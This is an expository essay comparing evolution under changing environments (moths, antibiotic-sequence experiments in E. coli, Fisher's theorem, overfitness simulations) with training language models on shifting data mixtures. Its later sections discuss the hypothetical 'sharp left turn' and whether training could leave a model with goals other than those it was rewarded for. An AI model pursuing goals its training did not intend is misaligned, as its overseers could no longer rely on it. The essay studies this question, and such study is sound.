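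Whether a population follows its optimum depends on how fast the optimum moves. Suppose it jumps back and forth between 0 and 1, and the average closes 1% of the remaining gap in each generation. After many cycles, the average moves within these limits:

| Generations between jumps | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

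With rapid jumps, the population settles near 0.5 and hardly responds to either optimum. Held and colleagues found the same two regimes for an optimum that wanders randomly around a central value. The population kept up when the optimum wandered slowly, but evolved as if the optimum were fixed at the central value when it wandered very fast. For a given overall rate and range, the average lag was the same whether the optimum drifted gradually or jumped.

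Language model training involves both fast and slow changes in the data. Successive batches can differ a lot in content, but they alternate so quickly that the model learns roughly their average. OLMo 2's late phase lasted about 12,000 steps for the 7-billion-parameter model, long enough for a shift in the average to have an effect. So a change of environment in the biological sense corresponds to a new phase rather than a new batch.

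### Fisher's theorem and the mixture loss

R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930, equates the rate at which fitness increases with the genetic variance in fitness. Mean fitness can fall in real populations, which seems to contradict the theorem because a variance is never negative. George Price argued in 1972, as did Steven Frank and Montgomery Slatkin in 1992, that the theorem describes only the part of the change in mean fitness that natural selection causes directly. The rest comes from changes in the environment, which here includes competitors and even the other genes in the population.

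The split is easy to derive for a population of several types. Let x_i be the share of type i and f_i its fitness. Selection changes the share to x_i′ = x_i f_i / f̄, and the environment then changes the type's fitness to f_i′. The change in mean fitness is

$$\bar f' - \bar f = \sum_i (x_i'-x_i)\,f_i + \sum_i x_i'\,(f_i'-f_i)$$

The first sum is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes in the environment. If the environment stays constant, only the first sum remains. *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) shows that this sum equals the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness.

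Suppose half the moths are dark, with a fitness of 1.2, and half are pale, with a fitness of 1.0, so mean fitness is 1.1. One generation of selection raises the dark share to 54.5% and the mean by 0.009, to 1.109. If the air then clears and the two fitness values swap, the mean drops by 0.018, to 1.091.

For gradual change, the split of mean fitness lines up term by term with the earlier split of the mixture loss:

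$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \mathrm{Var}(f) + \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial t}$$

$$\frac{dL_w}{dt} = -\eta\,\lVert\nabla L_w\rVert^2 + \sum_k \frac{dw_k}{dt}\,L_k$$

In each line, the first term is the effect of adaptation and the second is the effect of changing conditions. A population that follows a steadily moving optimum has constant mean fitness because the two terms cancel. Held and colleagues therefore use a separate measure, fitness flux, which adds up only the gains from adaptation.

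Part of this match is trivial, because the change in any weighted average can be split into changed weights and changed values. The more informative part is what determines the speed of adaptation. In the model of Gao and colleagues, who study the frequencies of many mutations at once, selection changes the vector of frequencies x at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = C\,s$$

Here, s lists the fitness effects of the mutations, and the matrix C contains their variances and covariances. The gain in mean fitness is sᵀCs, while the drop in loss from a gradient g is ηgᵀg. Genetic variation takes the place of the learning rate η, but it differs between mutations. A single mutation has variance x(1−x), where x is the fraction of the population that carries it, so a mutation carried by half the population responds to selection about 25 times as fast as one carried by 1%. A mutation that nobody carries cannot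 respond at all, however useful it would be, whereas a gradient step can immediately move a parameter in any useful direction.

### Is selection a kind of gradient descent?

Under strong simplifying assumptions, natural selection takes gradient steps on average. Let the genome be a list θ of d continuous numbers. A parent leaves one exact copy and one mutant θ + δ, and only one of the two survives. The mutation δ is tiny and equally likely to point in any direction, with variance s² in each component. The fitter offspring is slightly more likely to survive, so the mutant's chance is

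$$\tfrac{1}{2} + b\,\nabla f(\theta)\cdot\delta$$

where b measures the strength of selection. The expected change in the genome is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\delta\,\bigl(\tfrac12 + b\,\nabla f\cdot\delta\bigr)\Bigr] = b\,s^2\,\nabla f(\theta)$$

because δ averages to zero and its components are uncorrelated. This is a step up the slope of fitness with a learning rate of bs².

The two processes agree on average, but their individual steps differ greatly. Each mutation is random, and selection only keeps or discards it. The typical random movement per generation is about s√(d/2), which grows with the length of the genome even if the extra genes have no effect on fitness. Gradient descent is noisy too, but its noise comes from the choice of batch, not from trying random directions. The derivation leaves out larger populations, the mixing of genes between parents and the formation of new species.

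This argument is usually stated for a fixed fitness function, but it also applies to seascapes because the derivation uses the function only within a single generation. If the weather changes f between generations, each step still follows the current slope, just as each training step follows the current mixture loss. The difficulty arises when the population itself changes f. Male side-blotched lizards come in three throat colours, and each does well when a particular one of the others is common. Selection therefore favours each colour in turn, and no single function of the population could rise throughout the cycle. Alternating between web text and mathematics in training can also move a parameter in a cycle, but the developer's schedule drives that cycle.

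Another objection is that evolution has no explicitly represented objective. A training program defines its loss in code, but fitness isn't written down anywhere in the environment. This gives developers more control, since they can read and change the mixture weights, while biologists have to estimate fitness from experiments or genetic data.

It matters much less for the outcome of training. If z_y is the score behind the model's probability p_y for token y, the slope of the loss on one token is

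$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - \mathbf{1}[\,y = \text{next token}\,]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A program could use this difference to update the model without ever calculating the loss, and it would produce exactly the same model. Whether an objective is written down therefore can't by itself explain why two processes produce different results.

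### Bacteria in 24 different orders

Cairns, Borse and colleagues (2022), in *Strong selective environments determine evolutionary outcome in time-dependent fitness seascapes*, tested how much the order of environments matters. They grew the bacterium *E. coli* for 48 days, moving 2% of each culture to fresh medium every day, which allows roughly 270 generations in total. They divided the 48 days into four 12-day periods. In three periods the medium contained an antibiotic (nalidixic acid, rifampicin or spectinomycin), and in the other it contained none. Each drug was at half the dose that stops growth.

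The team tested all 24 possible orders of the four periods, plus five treatments that stayed the same throughout: each drug alone, all three together, and no drug. They ran all 29 treatments with and without a phage, a virus that kills bacteria, and repeated each combination 16 times. Of the resulting 928 populations, 900 survived. The team then grew a culture from one bacterium in each surviving population and tested it for resistance.

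| Drug | Resistance after constant exposure to that drug | Resistance after a changing sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Rifampicin | In most populations | In few or none |
| Nalidixic acid | In a minority, and only with phage | In few or none |
| Spectinomycin | In a minority, and only with phage | Common without phage, absent with it |

Constant exposure generally produced more resistance, as expected, since selection had four times as long to act. Spectinomycin was the exception, probably because of rifampicin. Mutations in the gene *rpoB* protect against rifampicin, and six of the eight bacteria that had such a mutation but no exposure to the phage also resisted spectinomycin, compared with four of the 17 that had the mutation and were exposed. The samples are small, but a pooled analysis of three genes showed the same pattern.

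Cairns and colleagues conclude that rifampicin and the phage drove most of the results, and that the timing of these strong agents mattered more than the order in general. Without phage, resistance to nalidixic acid depended on when the bacteria were exposed to rifampicin (p = 0.003), but not detectably on when they were exposed to nalidixic acid itself (p = 0.48). Although spectinomycin slowed growth most, to 36% of the normal rate compared with 46% for rifampicin, it had less influence on the other traits.

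Rifampicin resistance also faded after the drug was gone, probably because resistance lowers the bacteria's fitness when the drug is absent. The final level of resistance therefore tended to depend on how recently the bacteria had been exposed to the drug, although the statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.074). A machine-learning model could be used to infer from the final bacteria when they had been exposed to rifampicin, but it reconstructed the full sequence of drugs only modestly well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that language models keep similar traces of when they learned something.

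The experiment is a reason to ask which sources in a data schedule have large effects on skills they don't target. Science data in mid-training is one candidate, since it mattered far more after reinforcement learning on other subjects than before. But only the pattern of results is similar. Resistance fades because mutations that reduce fitness lose out to competitors, while a model forgets because new gradient updates overwrite its parameters.

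### Does rapid change favour simpler types?

Rappeport and Nitzan simulated a population in which every member is a rule for turning cues, such as temperature, into traits. In the basic version, a rule is a table of nine numbers, and its complexity is the number of nonzero entries. The environment has an ideal rule, and members whose traits are closer to the ideal leave more offspring. There are 2,000 members at each level of complexity and no mutations, so selection only changes each member's share of the population.

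In a constant environment, the winning level of complexity was usually that of the ideal rule. The best member of any one generation nearly always came from a more complex level, but it was a different member each time, because these rules fitted chance features of that generation. The authors call this "overfitness", after overfitting in machine learning.

However, simpler rules did better at the start, because a random simple rule is on average less wrong than a random complex one. Complex rules vary more in fitness, so by Fisher's theorem their average improves faster, and the right level of complexity eventually overtakes the rest. If a new and unrelated ideal rule replaces the old one every 50 generations, this process restarts each time and simpler rules stay ahead. The same trend appeared with polynomials and small neural networks.

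This result gives little reason to expect that a changing mixture makes a language model simpler. Developers change the mixture only a few times, and each new mixture overlaps heavily with the previous one. The number of parameters is also fixed, so models of different complexity do not compete during a training run.

The simulation does help to explain where the effects of order come from. Without mutations, the final share of each type is its starting share multiplied by its fitness in every generation:

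$$x_i(T) \propto x_i(0)\prod_{t=1}^{T} f_i(t)$$

The order of the factors doesn't change the product, so the same environments in any order give the same final population. Bayesian learning works the same way, with hypotheses in place of types and the probability each gives to the data in place of fitness. If developers chose among a fixed set of finished models this way, the model with the lowest total next-token loss would win, regardless of the order of the text.

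History matters in biological evolution because new mutations arise in genomes that earlier selection has shaped, and because types that die out do not return. Parks and colleagues describe mutations that help in one genetic background and harm in another, which limits the order in which they can accumulate. The *rpoB* mutations are a milder example, since their side benefit was much rarer after exposure to the phage. OLMo 2's trouble with mathematics answers in code suggests that gradient descent also builds on the results of earlier training.

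### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Natural selection | Changing data mixture |
|---|---|---|
| What adapts | A varied population | One set of parameters |
| Who changes the conditions | Mostly nobody, partly the organisms | The developer |
| Number of changes | Often continual | Usually one to four |
| Size of steps | Depends on variation and strength of selection | Depends on a learning rate, usually lowered on purpose |
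| Return of old conditions | Only if the environment repeats them | Replay, in any amount |
| After a harmful change | Decline or extinction | Restart from a saved checkpoint |

Several of these differences are smaller or absent in the laboratory. Cairns and colleagues planned every change of environment and froze samples every four days, as developers save checkpoints. Medical researchers have used reinforcement learning to choose sequences of drugs that hold back resistance, although Parks and colleagues note that clinical use is still limited. A planned experiment or a breeding programme is therefore a better comparison for mid-training than evolution in the wild.

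Even then, a population can hold a reserve that a single model lacks. A moth population can keep a few pale individuals through the smoky years, and their descendants spread when the air clears. In a model, replay has to maintain the old skill in the same parameters that training is changing to add the new one. But a single model can detect which conditions it is in. Rappeport and Nitzan simulated organisms that could not do this, and suggest that a signal identifying the current environment could change the outcome. Fruit flies live so briefly that different genetic variants may spread in different seasons, whereas longer-lived animals can sense the season and adjust. A language model is more like the longer-lived animal, because the text itself usually shows whether it is a proof or a web page.

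Organisms also change the environment that selects them. HIV mutates to escape immune cells, the immune system responds to the virus, and the value of each mutation changes as a result. Gao and colleagues estimated these values from viral sequences taken from 13 people over time. For more than 90% of the immune targets they studied, the benefit of escaping peaked no later than the immune response did. They suspect that the immune cells become exhausted.

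Pretraining text doesn't react to the model in this way, since the next document is the same whatever the model predicted for the last one. Developers provide a slower feedback when they test a model, find it weak at mathematics and add mathematics to the next phase. In reinforcement learning the feedback is direct, because the model trains on its own attempts. The comparison with coevolving organisms therefore fits post-training better than mid-training.

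### What human evolution can tell us

Many arguments about AI use human evolution as evidence. One is that selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people use contraception, so an AI might also end up with goals other than the ones its training rewarded. Pope (2023) rejects such inferences in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly grow much broader and the methods that kept it aligned stop working.

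Pope's argument is based on the two levels of human evolution. Selection shaped genomes, while each brain learned from scratch during its lifetime and lost nearly everything at death. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genome once. Once culture let people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they had learned, knowledge could build up about 100,000 times faster than through genes. Pope argues that this explains the sudden rise in human abilities, and that AI training has no comparable bottleneck to remove.

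The same structure weakens the argument from contraception, which treats early humans as a trained system and modern humans as that system in a new environment. But a modern person's brain has learned in modern conditions from birth, so Pope regards ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs with different data.

Mid-training continues to train the same network on new data, so it fits neither description. It is more like a person moving to another country as an adult than a species evolving over thousands of years. Pope also considers learning within a lifetime more informative about AI than evolution.

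This is a strong objection to predicting a language model's goals from what happened to humans. It is weaker against the narrower comparisons with moths and bacteria, which don't depend on brains or culture. Pope judges such comparisons by whether the mechanism behind an outcome is also present in AI training. The split between adaptation and changed conditions meets that standard, as does the lag behind a moving optimum, but the fading of mutations that reduce fitness does not.

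One reply to Pope is that the two-level structure may explain how far human behaviour departed from reproductive success, but a gap between what training rewards and what a system pursues could arise in other ways. In the dispatch experiments, for example, fine-tuning alone did not determine the model's motive. Those experiments are direct evidence from language models, though, and don't depend on the comparison with evolution.

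### Do changing pressures produce several motives?

Changing pressures are neither necessary nor sufficient to produce several motives. People have many motives, including hunger, curiosity and affection, and their ancestors lived through many environments, but this does not show that a model trained on a series of mixtures will acquire a separate motive from each phase.

Natural selection can favour several drives even in a constant environment. An animal that cannot reason about its number of descendants does well if it eats when hungry, avoids predators and cares for its young. Similarly, a fixed data mixture containing both generous and selfish characters could teach a model to imitate either.

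The bacterial experiment of Cairns and colleagues shows that the number of past environments is a poor guide to the number of adaptations, let alone motives. Bacteria exposed to changing sequences of pressures were less resistant to two of the three drugs than bacteria under constant exposure. Those exposed to all three drugs and a phage had about two likely resistance mutations on average. One adaptation could also protect against several pressures. Of four bacteria with mutations in two genes that control cell shape, three resisted all three drugs and the fourth resisted two.

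The inference also requires that a phase favour a particular motive and not just a skill, that later training leave that motive in place, and that the model act on it when it conflicts with another. Most data used late in pretraining does not obviously meet the first condition. Worked solutions and encyclopedia articles teach a model skills and facts, which it can use for almost any aim. Documents that describe how an AI chooses between aims are more likely to meet it, but a small share of contrary examples in later fine-tuning reversed most of their effect.

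A model that behaves differently in different contexts may have learned one conditional rule rather than several motives, much as some animals follow a single rule in growing a white coat in winter and a brown one in summer. To separate the effect of changing the data over time from the effect of having varied data, one could train two models on the same documents, half favouring one motive and half another. One model would get the two halves in separate phases, and the other would get them mixed throughout. If both models then divided their choices in the same way when the motives conflicted, the result would be due to the variety of the data rather than the schedule.
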